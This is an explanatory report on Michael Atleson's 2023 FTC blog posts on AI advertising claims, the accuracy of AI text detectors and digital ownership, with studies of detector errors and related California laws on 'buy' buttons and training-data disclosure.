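# Michael Atleson's 2023 FTC posts on AI detectors and digital ownership

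## What had Atleson already told companies about AI claims?

Michael Atleson is an American lawyer who worked for nearly twenty years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. In 2023 he wrote several posts about artificial intelligence (AI) for the agency's business blog, addressed to companies that make, sell and advertise AI products. "Watching the detectives", from July, warns companies that sell AI detectors, tools that estimate whether generative AI made a given text, image, recording or video. "Can't lose what you never had", from August, covers what sellers tell people they own, buy or create when a product is digital or AI-made. Both posts apply law much older than the technology and build on three posts from earlier that year.

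Atleson joined the FTC in 2006. A short biography, *Michael Atleson* (2025), describes him as a Senior Staff Attorney in the Division of Advertising Practices, working mostly on AI and online reviews. DLA Piper (2025), the law firm he joined that year, lists earlier positions as Counsel to the Director and Assistant Director for Regional Operations, and says he managed enforcement matters on AI and advertising.

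Atleson's first long treatment of AI was a report to Congress, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, which the FTC released in June 2022. Congress had asked the agency whether AI could help combat a broad range of online harms, several of them outside the FTC's jurisdiction. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* (2022), Khan, then the agency's chair, thanked Atleson for "primarily authoring" the report. She singled out its observation that almost all the harms on Congress's list were far older than the internet, though newer technologies amplify many of them, sometimes by design. In a second notice, DLA Piper (2025) credits the 82-page report with laying the groundwork for the FTC's approach to AI, though this praise deserves some discount because the firm was Atleson's new employer.

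The blog posts belong to a series called "AI and Your Business", and the biography credits Atleson with the whole series. His byline is on the February and May 2023 posts. A New York chamber of commerce reprinted the March post, *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*, under the FTC's name alone. The series continued into 2024, when Atleson told companies in *Succor borne every minute* that "your AI copilots are not gods". The law firm Perkins Coie summarized that post in *The FTC's Latest AI and Your Business*.

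### The law behind the posts

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Atleson held that these words already cover AI. DiResta (2024), who hosted him at a webinar in November 2023, reported in *An FTC Official Speaks About the Regulation of AI Technology* that he considered Section 5 more than sufficient and thought the agency needed no further legal authority. Unfairness and deception are separate grounds, each with its own test, and Atleson drew on both.

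The Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983), sets out three elements of deception. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, even if it has not actually misled anyone. Second, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller targets a particular group, the standpoint is that of a reasonable member of that group, so the FTC judges an advertisement to doctors differently from one to children. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect the customer's decision about the product.

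Materiality is seldom hard to show in an advertising case. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because it reasons that a business would not pay to advertise something its customers did not care about. Information about a product's purpose, safety, efficacy or cost is usually material too. Small print may not correct a misleading headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline. Obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously is generally allowed, but this exemption is narrow. The Commission once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as harmless puffery for a television antenna, because the phrase added weight to the seller's other inflated claims.

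Then there is substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold for a factual claim at the time it makes the claim. In its policy statement on the subject, which it appended to a 1984 decision, the FTC held that an objective claim carries an implied second one, that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for the first. A firm without that basis has therefore broken the law whether or not its claim turns out to be true. If the advertisement names a level of support ("tests prove"), the firm needs at least that level. If it names none, the Commission weighs several factors:

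- the type of claim and the product;
- the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of developing the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and advertises that tests prove it picks the right person nine times in ten. The company must have tests showing that result before the advertisement runs. If it has none, it has violated Section 5 even if a university later finds the figure correct. The later evidence may persuade the FTC to drop the matter or write a narrower order, but that decision is the Commission's, and it will not wait for a firm to assemble its proof. The rule is useful for AI products because investigators can ask for the seller's evidence before they try to measure the system's performance themselves.

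A practice can be unfair without any false statement. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, an injury to consumers is unfair if it is substantial, if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it, and if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. Congress put a definition derived from that statement into the FTC Act in 1994, according to an outline of advertising law from NYIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers in New York. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, but emotional harm ordinarily does not. The FTC conceded that buyers could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring independent experts to test every product first, but said this would be too expensive to be practical for individuals. It also gave a seller's failure to generate critical performance data as an example of a practice that hinders free choice.

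Atleson's posts rank well below these policy statements. They are staff guidance, which FTC employees publish and which neither binds the Commission nor creates new law. The FTC notes in its index of Commission-issued documents that even these are advisory and lack the force of law. Under the *Federal Trade Commission Operating Manual*, a formal industry guide binds neither the agency nor the public in an enforcement action. A company therefore breaks no law merely by ignoring a blog post; the FTC would have to prove a violation of Section 5 itself. The agency can also take posts down, as it did with some in 2025.

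Staff guidance can show companies where the agency's lawyers are looking. Mintz's *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI* (2025) treats such posts as law firms typically do, as a likely indication of the agency's thinking and enforcement approach, though not as formal guidance. The FTC has described its AI posts in stronger terms, as "clear and unequivocal messages from the FTC to industry" that consumer protection law has no AI exception. That is a large role for advice the commissioners have not voted on, though it is hard to dispute that the law has no such exception.

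### February: claims about what AI can do

Atleson (2023) published the first of the three earlier posts, *Keep your AI claims in check*, on February 27, 2023. He did not settle on a definition of artificial intelligence, but called it a hot marketing term that some advertisers would be unable to resist abusing. The FTC's 2021 guidance had concentrated on biased and discriminatory results, whereas Atleson stressed that some products might not work. The law firm Cooley also noted this shift in its summary, *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check*. Atleson called false or unsubstantiated claims about efficacy the agency's "bread and butter", a phrase Fox Business used in the headline of *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims*.

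Atleson put four questions to advertisers. The first was whether they were exaggerating what their product can do, or claiming something no current technology can do, such as making trustworthy predictions of human behavior. By Atleson's strictest standard in the post, a performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support or if it holds only for certain types of users or under certain conditions. A seller with a real test result can therefore still mislead by advertising it as if it applied everywhere.

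His second question was about claims that an AI product does something better than a product without AI, which sellers may use to justify a higher price or influence decisions about labor. Advertisers need adequate proof for such a claim and should not make it if that proof is impossible to get. Atleson also asked whether the product uses AI at all. He warned that FTC technologists can look inside it, and that using an AI tool during development does not put AI in the product.

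The remaining question is about risk. Atleson wrote that companies need to know the reasonably foreseeable risks of an AI product before they put it on the market, and that if it fails or yields biased results, they cannot simply blame the outside developer or say the technology is a black box. The other questions follow almost directly from the substantiation rule, but this one has more to do with unfairness because it concerns the care a company takes in releasing a product, whatever the advertising says.

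The FTC had already brought cases over such conduct. DiResta's list includes its suit against D.K. Automation, which marketed a cryptocurrency trading bot by claiming it would earn profits while buyers slept. It also includes a case against Everalbum, which applied facial recognition to customers' content after promising not to unless they turned the feature on.

### March: "fake AI" and the "AI fake"

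The March post called the February post's subject the "fake AI" problem and distinguished it from the "AI fake" problem, the use of AI to create or spread deception. People can use chatbots to write fake reviews or spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular target. They can use voice clones and deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of real people, for extortion and imposter scams. According to DiResta, the November webinar treated the same two situations as the common scenarios for deception involving AI.

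The FTC's important warning for companies was that Section 5 can reach anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is neither its intended nor its only purpose. This goes further than the February post. A firm that sells voice-cloning software may describe it accurately to customers, and the person who loses money to a cloned voice may never have seen the advertising. The deception test fits that situation awkwardly because it looks at what a seller conveys to a consumer. Unfairness fits better, but the FTC invoked both without saying which it would mainly rely on. It did note that it had already sued businesses for releasing potentially harmful technologies without reasonable measures to prevent injury.

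The FTC advised developers to ask at the design stage whether the risk of misuse was so high that they should not offer the product at all. If they went ahead, it wanted them to build in deterrents that third parties could not easily remove, and it regarded a warning to customers as hardly sufficient. It also cautioned advertisers who use these tools against misleading people with celebrity deepfakes or phony followers.

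The post also said that researchers were getting better at detecting AI-generated images, video and audio, but that text was harder and fraudsters would often have moved on by the time anyone caught their fake content. The FTC concluded that makers of generative tools should not rely too heavily on detection after release, and that consumers should not have to work out for themselves whether a scammer is using AI.

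### May: trust and manipulation

*The Luring Test*, the third post, which Computer Weekly dates to May 1, 2023, moved from deception to unfairness, and from what sellers claim about AI to what AI products do to their users. Atleson began with a loose version of the legal test, that a practice is unfair if it causes more harm than good, and then gave the full one. The loose version omits whether consumers could have avoided the injury, which matters since manipulation is troubling largely because it makes an injury harder to avoid.

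Atleson gave two reasons why people trust chatbots. Automation bias leads people to trust a machine's answers because it seems neutral. Anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things, leads them to trust a chatbot more when it is designed to use personal pronouns and emojis. Many chatbots also sound confident when their answers are fictional. Atleson worried that companies would use this "unearned human trust" to steer people, deliberately or otherwise, into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or employment. He added that a practice can be unlawful even if it does not harm every customer.

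Atleson's most specific instruction was that generative AI products should clearly distinguish organic content from advertising in their output, and that people should know when a commercial relationship is behind a recommendation. He said people should also know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine. He closed by warning firms that were dismissing their AI ethics staff that the cuts "might not be a good look" if the FTC asked how they had assessed risks.

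Aspen Digital, a program of the nonprofit Aspen Institute, chose *The Luring Test* for its first Reporting on AI Hall of Fame. It was the only post in the series to be chosen, though the biography calls the whole series "award-winning". The FTC reported that Aspen Digital had received hundreds of excerpts, and the post was the only winner from a government agency. The organizers liked the way Atleson's sentences treat companies as the designers of AI tools. He does this throughout the series, and it suits the law, since Section 5 applies to the businesses that build and sell a product.

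### Two gaps

By May 2023, companies had ample notice that they needed evidence for their claims about AI, but much less guidance on what that evidence should look like for a particular product. The February post covered toys, cars and chatbots, but Atleson did not pick one type of AI tool and examine how the accuracy figure used to sell it might mislead. AI detectors were an obvious candidate. In the March post, he discussed detection as something makers of generative AI might rely on too heavily, but he did not address the accuracy claims of the companies selling it.

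The three posts covered what a product does, how people might misuse it and how it might influence its users. They did not address what a customer acquires when paying for something digital, or whether a buyer is entitled to know that a machine made a book or picture. The closest Atleson came was a line in *The Luring Test* about knowing whether one is communicating with a person, which concerns conversations rather than the sale of finished works.

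## What does "Watching the detectives" say about AI detectors, and does the evidence support it?

Without the text of "Watching the detectives" or a dated summary of it, this report cannot describe the post's specific warnings to sellers of AI detectors or any advice to people who use them. Its subject alone shows that Atleson's focus shifted in July to the companies selling detectors. His March post had warned against overreliance on the tools, which, in the words of Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Cautions Against Use of AI Designed to Deceive*, "are lagging behind the AI technology".

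Doubts about detectors were common that month. On July 27, the law firm Foley & Lardner published *Can AI Detect AI?* (2023), a note whose full title adds that OpenAI thought not. Chambers and Kelley (2026) report in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that OpenAI has released several detectors and later deleted them as accuracy problems persisted.

The warning rests on the substantiation rule, which Atleson had already applied to AI products in general in "Keep your AI claims in check". The rule is much easier to apply to detectors than to a claim that a chatbot is helpful, because a detector classifies a document of known origin either correctly or incorrectly, and sellers usually advertise the percentage it gets right. Atleson (2025), in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, observed that the more objective and specific a claim is, the more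 it may invite scrutiny. He was discussing software that promises productivity gains, but a claim such as "99% accurate" is also objective and highly specific.

Atleson's February warning about claims that hold only under certain conditions also applies to AI detectors. Those conditions include the length and subject of the text, the model that generated it, and whether anyone edited it.

### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

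A detector can mislabel human work as AI-generated (a false positive) or AI-generated work as human (a false negative). Accuracy is the share of all documents it labels correctly, so it doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, even though a false positive may lead to an accusation against an innocent student while a false negative lets a cheat go unnoticed.

The number also doesn't account for how common AI text is among the documents. In an invented example, a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 98% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. If students used AI to write 100 of the essays, the detector flags 98 of them and misses two, and it also flags 18 of the 900 human essays. If only ten essays are AI-written, it catches nearly all of them but also flags about 20 of the 990 human essays.

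| AI-written essays out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 18 | about 16% | 98% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 20 | about two thirds | 98% |

The seller could advertise 98% accuracy in both cases, but in the second, a teacher who acts on every flag accuses two honest students for each dishonest one. The share of a detector's flags that are false is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of documents that are AI-generated, *d* is the share of those the detector catches, and *f* is the share of human documents it wrongly flags. If ten essays in 1,000 are AI-written, the detector could wrongly flag only about one human essay in 1,900 to bring that share down to 5%.

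Even a useless detector can have high accuracy. A program that labels everything "human" would be right about 990 of the 1,000 essays in the second case, and its seller could call it 99% accurate. A buyer needs at least the two error rates and some idea of how much AI text to expect.

### The tools on sale in 2023

One of the 14 tools in a large test behaved almost exactly like that imaginary program. For *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues ran 54 documents through each tool between March and May 2023, for a total of 756 tests. Twelve of the tools were publicly available, and two, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck, were commercial systems.

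Nine researchers each supplied six documents: an English text they had written, a machine translation of a text they had written in another language, two unmodified ChatGPT texts, a manually edited ChatGPT text, and a ChatGPT text rewritten by the paraphrasing tool Quillbot. They kept the human texts off the internet and out of email so that no language model could have been trained on them.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues scored the results in three ways, each giving different credit for partly correct answers. Averaged over the three, every tool scored below 80% and only five reached about 70%. Turnitin scored highest on the strictest measure, with 76%. Scores varied widely by type of document. The tools scored 96% on human-written English, 74% on unmodified ChatGPT text, 42% after manual editing and 26% after machine paraphrasing. They scored about 20 points lower on human writing when it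 had been machine-translated.

Most of the tools were biased toward classifying text as human-written. Eight of them flagged none of the 18 human-written documents. GPTZero flagged nine, including six machine translations. That is 50% of the human-written documents, not 50% of GPTZero's positive classifications, as the paper states. GPTZero also flagged 33 of the 36 AI documents, so nine of its 42 flags, or about a fifth, were wrong. Even specialists can confuse the two measures, which is a good reason for sellers to state which one they mean. Since two thirds of the test documents came from ChatGPT, the proportion of flags that were wrong would have been much higher in a class where few students used it.

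Content at Scale was the tool that labeled everything human, including all 36 AI texts, so its accuracy was 33% (18 of 54). According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025), its maker later renamed itself Workado, and the FTC brought a case against it over its accuracy claims, though the model in that case may not be the one tested.

The test used only nine documents of each kind, so it is too small to rank tools that scored close together, and it covers only one version of ChatGPT. But it supports the warning well. When the warning was issued in July 2023, four companies, including Content at Scale, were each claiming to have the best detector on the market. The following year, a University of Pennsylvania team built a larger benchmark called RAID and reached a similar view of the advertising. Chris Callison-Burch, a member of the team, told Axios in *Teachers still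 can't trust AI text checkers* (2024) that many sellers' claims were "too good to be true".

### Current claims and newer tests

Vendors now advertise accuracy close to 100%. Northern Illinois University cites Copyleaks' claim of 99.12% in a guide for its teachers. Chambers and Kelley found accuracy claims of up to 99.6% among Copyleaks, Turnitin, GoWinston and GPTZero, and called them largely unverified. Some vendors also claim false-positive rates below 1%. A 1% rate would halve the false flags in the invented example, but if ten of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, about half of all flags would still be wrong.

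Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They took 306 from 2013 to 2015, before large language models were in general use, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced several new versions of each, including a polished version of the existing abstract and a new abstract written from the article. The researchers then passed everything through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to evade detectors. They counted a text as flagged if it scored at least 0.5.

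| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstracts polished by AI, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Abstracts polished by AI, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Abstracts written by AI, 2013–15 | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Abstracts written by AI, 2023–25 | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | under 4% | about 4% |

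The zeros in the first row favor the vendors, but they do not quite establish a false positive rate below 1%. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of abstracts would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 306 of them. The old abstracts had also been public for years, so the detectors may have trained on some of them. Weber-Wulff's team avoided this risk by writing new texts.

The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which of those researchers used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent abstracts in theology but only 2% in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more, or their prose may look more like a model's, since scores rose with the proportion of long words and academic vocabulary. The study cannot separate these explanations.

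Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who uses AI honestly, to improve the wording, runs a greater risk of punishment than one who has AI write everything and then humanizes it. The detector scores support this comparison, though the researchers' prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which is more than a grammar check. Pangram was arguably right to flag AI in the polished abstracts, but its scores don't show whose ideas the abstracts contained, which is usually the issue in a misconduct case. The researchers also did not study student essays or actual disciplinary decisions.

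Some sellers of AI detectors also have a reason to tolerate false positives, because a company that charges to remove the signs of AI can profit by finding them in human writing. *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026), an investigation by the news agency AFP that The Star published in March, examined dubious detectors that also sell humanizing. An early version of this overlap appeared in the 2023 test, when the company Writer advised users of its detector to edit their text until it had less "detectable AI content".

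### Errors that fall on particular writers

An overall false-positive rate can also hide higher rates for some groups. Earlier research found that detectors were more likely to flag essays by non-native English speakers. Turnitin replied that in its product the difference was significant only for texts under 300 words. Autistic writers had reported similar trouble, and Chambers and Kelley set out to test it.

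Researchers collected 59,947 Reddit posts from 13 forums on autism and 12 general forums with a similar personal style. OpenAI's 2019 detector, designed to recognize text from the early model GPT-2, flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Since it flagged short texts more often and the autism posts were shorter, the researchers cut 33,216 of the longer posts to exactly 300 words and ran the detector again. It flagged 1.7% of these posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others, a slightly wider gap. After the researchers adjusted for features such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums.

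That amounts to about five extra flags per thousand posts. The result is weak evidence about Turnitin or GPTZero because the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic, some posts may have been AI-generated, and the detector is far older than the products schools buy today. It may still apply to some cheap products. When the researchers tried another free detector online, it returned exactly the same scores as OpenAI's, so its operator may have been offering the 2019 model under a new name.

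The usual explanation for such errors is that detectors tend to treat predictable wording and uniform sentences as signs of AI. That did not fit either, because posts from the autism forums were no more predictable or uniform than the rest. A seller that wants to call its tool fair to autistic writers would have to test it on their writing, because it could not infer fairness from their style.

### Which claims could a seller support?

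Detectors do best on unaltered AI text. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Alshammari and Rao, 2025) describes a March 2025 test of six detectors on 49 human answers to online questions, all from before 2022, and 49 answers to the same questions from the Chinese model DeepSeek. Copyleaks, QuillBot and GPTZero averaged between 98% and 100% on both sets. These are averages of the percentages the tools displayed, not the share of documents they labeled correctly. The other three did much worse. Two of them scored well on human writing but missed nearly all the AI text, averaging 3% and 8% on the DeepSeek answers.

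The three strong tools still averaged between 92% and 96% after QuillBot's paraphraser reworked the DeepSeek answers. A humanizing mode, applied to text from DeepSeek's reasoning feature, lowered scores more, to 71% for Copyleaks, 58% for QuillBot and 52% for GPTZero.

Results like these could support a fairly narrow advertising claim. Pangram could say that in a 2026 study it flagged 97% of abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had written from articles, and none of 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Copyleaks could report its scores on unedited DeepSeek answers. Neither could use those tests to advertise 99% accuracy on all kinds of text, reliable detection of edited or humanized writing, or equal treatment of all writers. The studies didn't test image, audio or video detectors, so a company selling those would need separate evidence. AFP's fact-checkers use visual detectors but back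 up the results with other evidence, since the tools sometimes make mistakes.

Even if a seller's claims about its detector are well supported, a flag does not prove that a student cheated. Cornell University told AFP that detection was unlikely to offer "a workable solution" to students submitting AI work as their own. Karr and colleagues advise teachers to look at drafts and revision histories and to ask students to explain their work.

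How much testing the law requires is less settled. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the standard for AI performance claims to involve information about both how a company trained its model and how it tested it. Test results also go out of date as new language models and humanizers appear. CyberScoop reported that the FTC's order against Workado requires evidence sufficient in "timeliness" as well as quality and quantity. A company that tested its detector only on ChatGPT text from February 2023 would have little basis for claiming that the detector catches text from the models people use now.

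## What does the post on digital ownership say about buying, making and training?

AI detectors try to establish who made a text. Atleson's August 2023 FTC post, "Can't lose what you never had," addresses the same uncertainty for buyers, along with an older one about what people get to keep when they pay for something digital. It begins in a record store, where a customer who buys an album need not worry that the staff will take it back or that another band recorded it. Atleson wrote that people who buy or make digital products often have no such clarity about what they own or control.

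He conceded early on that the answer may depend on intellectual property rights, which are generally outside the FTC's consumer protection jurisdiction. The agency can still act if companies are not upfront about what they are selling, who made it and how, or what rights people have in their own creations. Atleson closed with four recommendations, and he worded some much more firmly than others:

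- Sellers of digital products "must ensure" that customers understand the material terms, including whether they are buying an item or only licensing it. Changing those terms unilaterally, or undermining reasonable expectations of ownership, can also cause trouble.
- Selling AI-made items while trying to fool people into thinking that particular human creators made them is "obviously not okay".
- Platforms where creators develop and display work should be clear about creators' rights to access it and take it elsewhere, and about how the platform will use and present it. They should not change the terms later.
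- Companies that offer generative AI products "may need to" tell customers whether, and to what extent, the training data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material.

### "Buying" a license

Sellers of digital books, music, movies and games often invite customers to "buy" a title when they are getting only a limited license that the seller can revoke. Some customers learn this only when a title vanishes. In his *Letter to FTC on Digital Ownership Transparency*, Senator Ron Wyden cited people who lost access to digital copies from the anime distributor Funimation because another service, Crunchyroll, did not support them.

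Atleson cited two precedents. One involved about 17 million music CDs that Sony BMG sold with digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts copying and use. Buyers had to install the software to play the music on a Windows computer. It limited them to three copies of the disc and blocked direct transfers to some devices, including iPods.

In the main deception charge of its complaint, *In the Matter of Sony BMG Music Entertainment* (2007), the FTC alleged that by selling the CDs, the company had at least implied that people could use them on a computer in the usual ways, to listen to, copy and transfer music. The FTC then listed the restrictions Sony BMG had not adequately disclosed, and alleged that they were material and that failing to disclose them adequately was deceptive "in light of the representation made".

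Under the settlement, which the FTC announced in *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*, Sony BMG had to disclose such limits on its packaging and pay customers up to $150 if trying to remove the software had damaged their computers. Sony BMG admitted no violation. Atleson dated the settlement to 2008, but the FTC announced it in January 2007. He may have confused it with a separate case against Sony BMG over children's privacy, which ended with the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Decree and Order for Civil Penalties* (2008).

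The baseball matter is closer to the problem of licenses, but it has less legal weight. Atleson wrote that buyers who were told they would "own" Major League Baseball videos ran into unexpected restrictions. He was probably referring to the episode covered in Techdirt's *MLB's Latest Efforts To Screw Fans* (2007), in which fans lost game videos they had bought when the DRM changed. Atleson said FTC staff "resolved" the matter. The agency's list of *Staff Closing Letters* shows that they did so on October 9, 2008, with a letter to the lawyer for MLB Advanced Media, the league's internet business. Staff send such letters when they end an inquiry, but the letters do not bind the company as a consent order would.

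Neither precedent produced a ruling that a "buy" button on a licensed product is deceptive. Sony BMG's customers owned their discs, and their trouble was with undisclosed limits on using them. The precedents do support the broader principle that a seller cannot create an expectation and then defeat it with terms the customer never noticed. Project DISCO's *DRM, Disclosure, and Marketplace Preferences* quotes an FTC official's remark at an earlier forum that companies should expect a call from the agency "if your marketing giveth and your EULA taketh away" (a EULA is an end-user license agreement). The phrase "must ensure" still goes a little beyond the deception test, which does not require every customer to understand.

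### Changes after the sale

A notice at checkout does little for someone whose product changes a year later. Atleson's examples include companies that restrict repairs, switch off hardware remotely or charge subscriptions for normal features. He also mentions families who cannot access a dead relative's digital purchases. Wyden's letter gives the further example of e-books by Roald Dahl, R.L. Stine and Agatha Christie, whose text changed without notice after purchase.

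Atleson did not say which part of Section 5 would cover these cases. If a seller promised permanent access, deception is the obvious charge. If its terms reserved the right to change anything, the FTC might have to argue unfairness instead. It did so in part of the Sony BMG case, alleging that the hidden software exposed computers to attack and was unreasonably hard to remove. The advocacy group Public Knowledge argued in *After a Day Long Hearing on How to Protect Consumers from DRM*, its account of a 2009 FTC hearing in Seattle, that telling customers about DRM would help them choose but would not fix a security hole.

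Speakers at that hearing largely agreed that notice before purchase would reduce some of the harm, though content owners' representatives questioned the need for it. Mary Engle, an FTC official, explained that the agency used its rulemaking authority only when Congress told it to. Fourteen years later, Atleson still relied on the general wording of Section 5.

### California's rule on "buy" buttons

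California has since restricted sellers' use of words such as "buy" and "purchase" when a reasonable person would take them to mean unrestricted ownership of a digital good. The law, AB 2426, took effect on January 1, 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Actions Under California's Digital Goods Disclosure Law Reach Video Games* describes two ways to comply. A seller can state clearly before the transaction that the customer is getting a license, and link to the full terms. Alternatively, the seller can have customers acknowledge at the time of the transaction that they are getting a license, with a complete list of restrictions and, where relevant, a warning that the seller may revoke access.

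Lewis Rice's *Do You Own Your Digital Library?* explains that the law does not apply to free content, to subscriptions that give access only while they last, or to goods the seller cannot revoke. Violations can bring civil penalties of up to $2,500 each and misdemeanor charges. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, added a license notice to customers' shopping carts three months before the deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *A New California Digital Content Law Establishes New Requirements for Advertisers*.

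Plaintiffs are now testing the statute's reach. In early 2026 a customer who bought a digital copy of the game *Elden Ring Nightreign* brought a proposed class action against GameStop. The checkout button said "Place Order", so the plaintiff relies on language elsewhere on the site, including "buy online" and a reward on "all purchases". Collins (2026), in *Selling Digital Goods in California?*, treated the case as one of the first signs that class-action lawyers are taking up the law. Maryland's similar statute took effect in October 2025, and Frankfurt Kurnit listed a New York bill as pending.

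AB 2426 makes the first half of Atleson's first recommendation a legal requirement in California for the goods it covers. It does little about the second half, since a seller that discloses its right to revoke a movie may still revoke it. There is no evidence that his post influenced the legislature, and the idea of notice before purchase is much older than the post or the law.

Advocates have continued to press the FTC to act nationwide. In *Wyden to FTC*, Senator Wyden's office announced that he had urged Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair in 2025, to stop misleading offers to "buy" online content. Public Knowledge joined 16 groups that want the FTC to define "digital sale" so that it reflects traditional ownership rights. Such a definition would go further than the California law, which lets sellers say "buy" if they explain what they mean by it.

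### AI work under a human name

The record store customer also knew who had made her album. Atleson pointed to fake new songs supposedly by known recording artists, and to books generated by a language model but sold as human work. Companies that deceptively sell such content to consumers "are violating the FTC Act", he wrote, without the hedging he used elsewhere. His certainty is justified, because a false artist's name misleads buyers about the main thing many of them are paying for, and the deception test needs no adjustment for AI.

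Atleson's recommendation covers passing off AI items as the work of "particular human creators", but his discussion also includes books sold "as if authored by humans", which could include one with an invented author. Neither creates a general duty to label AI work. If a seller offers an AI-generated picture and implies nothing about its maker, the FTC would have to show that buyers reasonably assumed a person made it and that this mattered to them. It would also have to prove how the picture was made. Because AI detectors make errors, the seller's own records would probably be better evidence than a detector's score.

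Atleson ended the post with four American musicians who toured South America in the 1960s pretending to be the Beatles and were found out when audiences saw and heard them. AI could now produce fake "long lost" Beatles recordings that are harder to expose. He joked that a company selling them could hardly defend itself by saying its customers hadn't bought the fakes, only licensed them.

Atleson was more cautious about the platforms where artists and writers publish. These platforms may close or change their terms, and creators can then lose work that took years to build. He wrote that the FTC "may take a close look" if a platform breaks promises it made when creators signed up, but this warning doesn't cover platforms that made no promise. A small-business owner who commented on the post asked what would happen to company records stored with a cloud service if the license ended, and argued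 that customers should get all their data back in a usable format. Under Atleson's recommendation, the service would have to explain its policy but would not have to return the data that way.

### Must a company reveal its training data?

Atleson's last and most adventurous argument concerns generative models, many of which train on people's creative work and can reproduce bits of it. He acknowledged that this raises complicated issues beyond consumer protection law, which were then playing out "in courts and on picket lines". But he thought a company could still deceive customers, or treat them unfairly, if it did not "come clean" about how much a tool's output might reflect protected material.

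Atleson gave two reasons why customers might care what a generative AI tool was trained on. The information could affect which tool they choose, and businesses could be liable if they use output that infringes someone's rights. The second reason is stronger. A design agency that sells a client a logo could lose money if the image turns out to copy another company's character, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe may not care what it was trained on.

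One objection is that silence deceives only if it leaves a misleading impression about something material. Companies omit many facts about how they make their products, and most omissions break no law. In its Sony BMG complaint, the FTC met this objection by identifying an implied claim that the discs would work like other CDs. It would need to identify a similar claim for an AI tool. If a company advertises an image generator for commercial use, customers may reasonably infer that ordinary use carries no unusual risk of infringement. Such a claim is harder to find when a company simply offers a general chatbot.

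Atleson compared training data with environmental claims, an area where the FTC often sues sellers for deceiving consumers about how they made a product. The analogy works well for a company that falsely advertises a model "trained only on licensed images". It is less useful when the company has said nothing about its training data, because the FTC then has no claim to test, unlike when a seller calls a shirt organic.

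Atleson's recommendation also doesn't fully match his reasons. His reasons concern output that may reflect protected works, but he advised disclosing whether the training data includes them. A model may train on millions of copyrighted pages and rarely reproduce any, so a business worried about a lawsuit would find tests of how often the tool copies more useful than an inventory of its data. Given these difficulties, his argument could not support wording much stronger than "may need to."

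### California's training-data law

A legislature can require disclosure without proving that withholding the information would mislead anyone. California did so in AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The law covers free systems and releases going back to 2022. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model, as Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) note in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*.

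*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics in California's training data law, AB 2013. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contains material protected by intellectual property rights or is entirely in the public domain. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

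xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement on March 4, 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state has more room to regulate, and found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", in words that Bloomberg Law quoted in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). It was not a complete defeat. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his view that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood of success it needed.

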